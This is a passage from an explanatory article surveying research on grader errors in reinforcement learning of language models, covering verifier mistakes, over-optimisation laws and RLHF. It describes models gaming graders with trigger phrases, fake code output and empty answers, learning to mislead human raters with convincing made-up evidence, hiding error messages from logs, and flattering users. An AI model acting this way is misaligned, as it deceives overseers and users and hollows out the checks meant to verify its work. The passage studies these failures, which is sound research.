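The factor $(1-p)^2$ in the formula is zero if the model never answers correctly. Even a perfect grader then has nothing to reward. For a model that answers correctly now and then, a perfect grader brings it from an error rate of $p_0$ to one half in a time of

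$$t = \frac{2\,(2p_0-1)}{\eta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

This is about $5/\eta$ if the model starts out right one time in ten, $20/\eta$ if one in a hundred, and $200/\eta$ if one in ten thousand. Real training does worse because it relies on a few attempts per question. With eight attempts and a success rate of one in ten thousand, only about one group in 1,250 contains a right answer, and the model learns nothing from the others. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can sharpen a model's existing ways of reasoning but can't reliably give it new ones.

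*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports data that partly support this. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With less randomness in its sampling, the untrained Qwen model got 53.3% of test questions right on the first attempt and 93.8% within sixteen attempts. After training with a perfect grader, it got 85.6% on the first attempt but only 91.0% within sixteen. So Qwen became much more reliable at sums it could already do, but did not become able to do more of them. But OLMo's score within sixteen attempts rose from 81.0% to 96.2%.

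The formula describes a single question, but a language model uses the same parameters for every question. Training on sums it sometimes gets right may help it solve others that it couldn't before. The limit therefore applies most strictly when a right answer needs something that no rewarded answer uses.

A model can learn from a grader's mistake only if it sometimes writes an answer that triggers the mistake. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept any answer that contained the word "python". This did no harm to a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word.

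### Mistakes that a policy can learn to cause

Now suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers, every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of other wrong answers. At the start, half the model's answers are right, 49% are wrong without the phrase, and 1% are wrong with it. The overall false-positive rate is then about 3%, and $J$ is 0.87, which looks excellent.

To see what training does, we can use the *replicator equation*, a standard model of natural selection. Each kind of answer grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its own average reward $f_i$ minus the policy's average $\bar f$:

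$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x_i(t) \propto x_i(0)\,e^{f_i t}$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of answers of kind $i$. This is simpler than GRPO, and the time units are arbitrary.

| Time | Right | Wrong, plain | Wrong, with phrase | Average reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 91% | 6% | 2% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 96% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.01 |
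| 20 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 39 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

The average reward keeps rising, but accuracy climbs to 96% and then falls towards zero, so anyone who stopped at time 6 would report a success.

The sign of $J$ still shows at every moment whether accuracy is rising or falling, since accuracy starts to fall exactly when $J$ reaches zero. But $J$ changes as training removes the wrong answers that the grader catches and leaves the ones it misses. The grader's false-positive rate therefore goes from 3% to nearly 100%, even though the grader itself has not changed.

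The exploit takes over only because the grader rejects a tenth of right answers. If the grader accepted them all, right answers and answers with the phrase would get the same reward, their ratio would stay at 50 to 1, and accuracy would level off at 98%. Needlessly strict grading can therefore be dangerous when there is a loophole, because exploiting it then gets more reward than answering correctly.

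Egashira and colleagues tested errors of this kind. They call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. They added specific mistakes to a perfect grader and trained both models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model got right on the first attempt.

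| Grader's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
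| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

They sort the results into three outcomes. In a *delay*, the model learns more slowly but reaches about the same level, as it mostly did with random errors and false negatives. In a *plateau*, it improves and then gets stuck, as with "Certainly" and the near misses. In a *collapse*, it gets worse, as with "python". Egashira and colleagues later found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

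The false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo learned to fill its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify them.

### Why one word is worse than another

With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. With "python", it wrote some code, then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a phrase's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to answers containing it:

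$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain phrase $t$ and $A^*$ is the advantage under perfect grading. The value is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be better than average. They chose 51 three-word phrases from the untrained model's answers and trained a separate model for each, with a grader that accepted anything containing the phrase. Four of their examples show the pattern.

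| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding a phrase that accompanies good work leads to a plateau, because the model keeps doing the work until every answer contains the phrase and there are no differences in reward left to learn from. Rewarding a common phrase that accompanies bad work leads to collapse. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" repeated its instructions. A rare phrase that accompanies bad work tends to disappear before the model learns to rely on it.

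Accuracy collapsed even though the grader accepted every right answer. Under the replicator equation this shouldn't happen, because right answers and accepted wrong ones would earn the same. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a formula that helps explain it. Let $a$ be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and $h$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the grader accepts every right answer, the log-odds of $h$ change at the rate

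$$a(1-a)\Bigl[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; h\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2\Bigr]$$

where $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in which to move the parameters to get more right answers, more accepted wrong answers and more rejected answers. The second term always favours accepted wrong answers, and more so as they become common. The first term favours them too if the change that helps right answers against rejected ones helps accepted wrong answers even more.

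For a learner with one logit for each of the three kinds of answer, the bracket comes to $2h-1$. Accepted wrong answers then become a larger share of accepted answers only if they are already the majority. A language model doesn't have a separate logit for each kind of answer. Writing fake code earns a reward on every sum, but the right answer changes from sum to sum, so that habit is probably much easier to strengthen.

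A grader's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm its errors do. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, so that near misses passed only on one side of the right answer. The new grader made fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, but training went worse, probably because the one-sided errors pushed the model to over- or underestimate. Consistency also matters. When the grader accepted "python" answers only half the time, the model did not learn to give them, since right answers earned twice as much reward on average.

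### How often real graders are wrong

These experiments used artificial mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's survey collects measurements of real graders, including those by Cai and colleagues (the first two rows below) and El Mansouri and colleagues (the third). MATH-500 is the set of math problems Wang and colleagues used as a test in the sail experiment.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ |
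|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

All three have a clearly positive $J$, so if their errors were random, all three would lead a model to the truth eventually.

Checkers that follow fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct, often written in a different notation or format. Huang and colleagues found that such checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. These checkers can also accept wrong answers. Xin found one that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

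Software tests can make the opposite mistake and pass a wrong program. Rajan used an automated attacker to look for programs that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong, and it found them for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software bugs. Proof checkers don't have this problem as long as the formal statement is right.

A language model used as a judge usually errs towards accepting, and its mistakes can be very easy to trigger. Zhao and colleagues found judges that approved empty responses, such as a single colon or the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such responses and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, but GPT-4o accepted only 14.6% and o1 only 6.0%. These are old models, but Gupta and Joshi report that larger judges are not reliably safer.

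Models trained against judges find these weaknesses. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues trained a model against a judge ten times on mathematics problems, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, a trick nobody had shown the model.

A model can also grade itself, using its most common answer to each question as the answer key. Zuo and colleagues found that only 37% of these keys were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because the wrong answers varied and rarely matched a wrong key. As the model's answers converge on the most common one, wrong answers match wrong keys more often. In a study by He and colleagues, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

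But models don't always learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied mistakes already present in a deployed suite of programming tests, rather than artificial ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests added 8.37 points to the training reward but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The share of reward that came from wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps. A likely reason is that each faulty test missed a different bug, so the model had no general trick to learn.

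### Results that don't fit the simple theory

Some experiments with random errors also don't match the formula, in both directions. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues, who reversed every reward on 40% of their training questions. $J$ was −1 on those questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, close to the 75.85% it reached when trained without errors. The correct rewards on the other 60% seem to have outweighed the reversed ones, which makes sense if the questions require the same skills. General skill would then depend on the average of $J$ over all the questions, which here is 0.2.

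However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed only 30% of the rewards. The average $J$ was 0.4, which in theory should merely have slowed learning. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points of accuracy. Some loss was expected because the training had a fixed length and a penalty for drift, but the theory does not explain why the loss varied so much between models.

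The simple theory ignores differences between models and assumes that each training step is small and exact. Real training takes large, noisy steps, and if these change the model too much, it may lose abilities it can't recover. So "random errors only slow learning" is a fair rule for many models at moderate error rates, but not a guarantee.

### Errors that help

Some grader errors speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers even if the grader scores everything correctly. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and comes up 1% of the time, while a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and comes up 30% of the time. The remaining 69% of outputs are split evenly among 69 bad answers, each with a reward of −1.

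The average reward is −0.44, so both the best and the mediocre answer score well above it. For a learner with one logit per answer, the best answer's logit rises by $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$ and the mediocre answer's by $0.3 \times 1.24 = 0.37$, each times the step size. The mediocre answer gains so much that the best answer's probability falls by about 9% per unit of step size. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the best answer becomes the only one above average, and its probability rises by about 2% per unit of step size.

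Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They also identify harmless errors, such as a wrong score for an answer the model almost never gives, or for a bad answer whose score stays below average.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on prompts that imposed two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the model could end up meeting only the easy one under the half-point reward, while it learned to meet both under the stricter reward. But in some other cases with one easy requirement, the stricter reward failed and half points worked.

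This complicates the proxy view, because here a grader with a worse standard gets the learner to the right answer sooner. But that happens only because the grader still scores the right answer highest despite its error.

### When random rewards raise scores

If $J$ is zero, the formula predicts no improvement. But in 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

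Researchers have proposed several explanations. Shao and colleagues think the cap that GRPO puts on each update favours whatever the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to work well. Chen and colleagues replied that the cap's effect is too small to explain the result, and that a strong model loses little from random rewards because few of its answers are wrong.

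Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with false rewards makes the model recall these memorized problems. On LiveMathBench, another set of problems, the paper reports only a marginal gain, which came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This looks more like an improvement in formatting than in mathematical ability.

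Memory can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems. The experiments used versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. Early versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Once the model had started the final stage of that training, on high-quality and task-focused text, some runs with random rewards produced large gains.

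Mao and colleagues compared a version of the model from just before that final stage with one from just after it began. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Neither the rewards nor the quality of the answers can explain the difference, so it must come from what each version had already learned. Mao and colleagues conclude that training can bring out a dormant ability without any information about which answers are right.

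The best runs improved much more than the average. One raised the later version's accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%. But the researchers had to check the answers to know which of the 16 runs was best, and choosing a run by its accuracy is itself a form of correct feedback. The average gains are better evidence, and they are still well above zero.

A model can improve without learning anything new by giving its most likely answers more often. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, sampling with less randomness raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%. Any training that concentrates a model's output on its most likely answers could have a similar effect, provided those answers are usually right. A higher benchmark score after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything true. Researchers need to compare it with the score after random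 rewards.

### What would settle the matter

Moya and colleagues prove that studying the training run alone can't show whether a grader is rewarding wrong answers. Suppose a grader accepts the same set of answers in two possible worlds, and all of them are right in one world but some are wrong in the other. The rewards are the same in both, so every update and every later answer has the same distribution too. No program given only the training record can distinguish the two worlds, and no correction based on that record is guaranteed to reduce accepted wrong answers without also reducing right ones.

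Somebody therefore has to check some of the accepted answers independently. In the example with the phrase, the average reward rises even as more of the accepted answers are wrong. The reward goes from 0.90 at time 6 to 0.91 at time 20 and 0.95 at time 39, but people who checked 100 accepted answers at each of those times would find about 4 wrong ones at time 6, 14 at time 20 and 52 at time 39. Moya and colleagues also used such checks to adjust the training of a language model whose reward was rising while its accuracy fell, and the adjustment reversed the decline in accuracy.

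Occasional access to a perfect grader may be enough to make up for a flawed one. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader at every tenth step, the runs that had reached a plateau mostly recovered. To prevent the collapse with "python", they needed it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger phrases, but they learned to combine them with correct work.

The outcome may also be predictable before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that decided it. A program could score every explanation exactly. They trained the model with several faulty graders and also scored every answer with the exact program. One faulty grader checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't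 penalize naming unnecessary ones. The model learned to list eight features when three were enough. Its reward reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. When the model was trained with exact rewards, its true score rose to 0.87.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. The lenient grader preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. A grader that based its scores only on the final decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. It still did less damage than the lenient grader, because nearly every answer soon received full marks and training stopped having any effect. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the kind of failure but did not reliably predict its size.

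Most of the evidence still comes from artificial errors, small models and short runs. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. The decisive experiment would train several families of models for much longer against ordinary test suites and judges, and regularly check accepted answers on problems newer than the models. If accuracy kept rising to the level reached with perfect grading, the errors would only have slowed training, as defenders of the grounded-reward view hope. If accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, the proxy view would be right about those graders. The runs described here lasted 1,410 steps for random errors, 800 for leaky tests and 500 for trigger words, and a run that looks successful at that length can still fail later.

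## What happens when the grader is a person or a model of one

When there is no answer key, developers rely on human judgement, usually through a reward model. People's mistakes are rarely random. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which raters overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. A policy can learn to produce all of these features, so its answers may be judged correct more often without becoming more accurate. The gap between ratings and accuracy depends partly on how strongly training optimises for a high score, an effect that researchers at OpenAI measured in 2022.

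### The over-optimisation law

Human ratings are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a policy to score well with a small model and used the gold model to check the results.

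They measured how far training had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}\right]$$

To calculate it, take answers from the trained policy, work out how many times likelier each one has become, and average the logarithms. A policy that always gives an answer it used to give 1% of the time has moved by log 100, or about 4.6 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning follows

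$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The starting policy's score counts as zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the small model's errors reduce it later. The small model's own score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to $d$. The table uses invented values: $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.25$ and a small model's score of $0.7d$.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Small model's score | Gold score |
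|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.01 |
| 49 | 7 | 4.9 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| 144 | 12 | 8.4 | −0.25 |

The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is about 4.1 here, and falls back to its starting value of zero at $e$ times that distance. Because the KL divergence is $d^2$, the divergence at that point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

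Gao and colleagues found a similar curve for *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers and a sentence about a tornado from 100. The score it gave its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

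From 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. So the gold model's scores for riddles were imperfect too. The law describes drift from one model's scores, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between raters' judgments and what people really want.

They suggest two causes for the shape of the curve. If the small reward model's score were true quality plus random noise, choosing answers by score would partly mean choosing answers whose scores were too high by chance. With well-behaved noise, this slows improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the model may score very long ones highly even when the extra length adds nothing.

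Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Later work has mostly confirmed and extended the law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that, with these methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Size may therefore matter more than Gao and colleagues found.

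Developers can also collect fresh ratings as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score if the constants stay the same. In the invented example, splitting the run in two would raise the score at $d = 10$ from 0.24 to 1.98. Each further stage adds less, because the gain grows with the logarithm of $k$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains.

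The main revision concerns the amount of feedback, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that a policy that moves at most $K$ nats and learns from $M$ comparisons can improve on its starting point by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in answer quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that quality follows a bell curve. Moving $K$ nats can then raise average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons set the other limit, because they give information only about the answers they include. They include at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

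With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of one in a thousand, the second limit is 6.4 nats, which allows a gain of 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise these figures only to 8.7 nats and 4.2σ, so the feedback needed grows exponentially with how much a developer wants to optimise. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The pattern explained 97–99% of the variation, but a model again stood in for people.

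### Learning to persuade

Wen and colleagues tested human raters on two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 hired raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

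For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on people's ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the full suite, because raters in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
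|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's wrong program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full suite. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the suite, but raters easily found its error because its structure was clearer.

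Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since examined the experiment's code and argue that bugs may explain much of the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, they report that the program cut the stories off after about 480 tokens, although the average story has about 5,000. For 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

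Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model that reasoned in writing before it answered, and they gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

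Wen and colleagues respond in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They point out that such cuts are common in popular training software and that people in a hurry can't check a long document either. This fairly describes some real uses, but it narrows the finding. When the model can't find the answer and the grader can't check it, the model can improve only by sounding convincing, but when both have the facts, being right may be the easiest way to convince the grader.

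The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained models in only one of the three settings. Their criticism therefore weakens the programming result less, although about 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also studies missing information, using a mathematical model. The model assumes that the policy sees everything and the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers whatever seems better given that belief.

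Write $J$ for the true average value of what a policy does and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average value in the eyes of the raters. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. The two are related by

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $E^+$ is the average amount by which raters overestimate the outcome, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. The policy can therefore raise its score by doing better work, by making bad results look better, or by spending effort on making good results more visible.

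In one example, an agent installs a driver and then tries to install a second program, with the option of adding a command that hides error messages. If the second installation succeeds, the success appears in the log whether or not the agent adds the command. If it fails and the error is hidden, the log looks as though the agent stopped after the driver. The agent scores 5 points lower for a visible failure than for stopping after the driver, and $5+r$ points lower for a hidden failure, where $r$ is a penalty for hiding it.

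A rater who sees nothing about the second program in the log might suspect a hidden failure with probability $q$. The log then looks worth $-q(5+r)$, and hiding the error pays whenever

$$q < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, a rater who thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely values the clean log at −3 and the visible failure at −5. Hiding the failure scores worse than showing it only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a clean-looking log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding failures this way *deceptive inflation*. It has the same effect as the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

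Making raters more suspicious can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the second installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. A very suspicious rater marks the short log down, and the agent learns to attempt the second installation anyway to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*.

They prove that if RLHF's best policy differs from the truly best one, it must show at least one of these faults. RLHF's choice has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower real value $J$, so by the formula it must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy.

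The theorem assumes that raters do not know which policy they are judging. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy and the environment exactly would not be fooled on average. Training can also account for what raters can't see, and a version that did so found the best policy in three of four small simulations where standard RLHF went wrong. But this correction requires knowing what raters believe when they see each log. Even then, their choices may not reveal which outcome they want, which is why the correction failed in the fourth simulation.

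### Telling people what they want to hear

A rater who can see everything may still prefer agreement to accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and reward models preferred well-written answers that agreed with a user's mistake over correct ones a significant share of the time.

Sharma and colleagues then optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. This increased some kinds of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistakes, but the overall effect was mixed. But picking the best of many answers with this reward model consistently gave more sycophantic results than picking with a reward model meant to avoid sycophancy.

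OpenAI saw a much larger effect in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, so flattering that the company began to withdraw the update after three days. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in trials with some users, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Like the artificial graders that rewarded a certain phrase, the thumbs-up rewarded something that often accompanies a good answer but that a model can also produce without one.

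The problem persists in current models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports tests of 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave users more reasons for what they were already inclined to do than against it, and on average each one agreed with users and flattered them. Newer models were neither better nor worse than older ones. These tests measure one-sidedness better than they measure error, since the user's inclination may well be sensible and every reason given for it may be true.

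*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in the SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu families of open models. Most of it had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Training with human preferences, which researchers usually blame for sycophancy, played only a secondary role.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the proxy view, that models flatter because graders rewarded flattery. It fits the shaping view better, since imitation had already produced a habit that rewards could strengthen or weaken. But these models learned directly from preferences, without reinforcement learning against a reward model, so RLHF may have a larger effect. The GPT-4o episode shows that a change in the reward can make sycophancy much worse in a single update.

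### What a model represents and what it says

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the right one, or because it says something other than what it internally represents as true. Training on human feedback could cause the second kind of error without damaging the model's knowledge.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a third possibility, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning speech without regard for whether it is true. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to one camera being waterproof and 10% to another. An honest model would call only the first waterproof, and a consistent liar only the second. An indifferent model might call both waterproof because that sells cameras, so its claims, unlike the liar's, would not depend on those probabilities.

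Liang and colleagues propose a "Bullshit Index", which rises as the connection between a model's beliefs and its claims weakens. They tested models on shopping and political questions and on 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants, and found that RLHF made bullshit significantly worse. Some kinds of bullshit also became more common when models reasoned in writing before answering. One was *paltering*, misleading people with literally true statements, which a grader that only checks facts would miss.

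Wen and colleagues tested whether their trained model's internal activity contained information that its answers didn't reflect. They used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. An earlier probe had been used on a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Given one flawed and one sound program, that probe could pick out the flawed one 99.3% of the time. On Wen and colleagues' model, which was trained with RLHF, probes did little better than guessing.

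The trained model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the probe may have tested for the wrong sign. On the story questions, the model more likely didn't know the answer, because it usually hadn't seen the part of the story that contained it. If so, its invented quotations were closer to bullshit than to lies. A remedy that tries to extract what a model really believes can't help when the model has no belief about the answer.

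### What human feedback gets right

Human feedback can still make models more accurate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* notes that truthfulness is the quality people most often demand of AI. The over-optimisation curve also rises before it falls. The clearest evidence is the rise from 49% to 72% in the repaired version of Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the reward model had learned from general chatbot preferences and had no answer key for the stories.

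*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that RLHF made InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, worse on some public language datasets. Mixing in more training on ordinary text reversed much of the decline.

Defenders of RLHF also point to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the penalty makes training work like the updating of a belief. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward acts as the evidence. Suppose the starting model gives a right answer a thousand times as often as a flattering wrong one, and let $\beta$ now stand for the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the wrong answer becomes the more common one only if the reward model scores it higher by more than

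$$\beta \log 1000 \approx 6.9\,\beta$$

If the right answer starts out only twice as common, a margin of $0.69\,\beta$ is enough. The penalty therefore protects an answer well if the starting model gives it far more often than the alternatives, and much less if the rates are close. Unfortunately, many of the questions where the rates are close are likely to be hard for raters too.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. They caution that this may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy near the peak gold score but can't raise that peak.

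### When staying close is not enough

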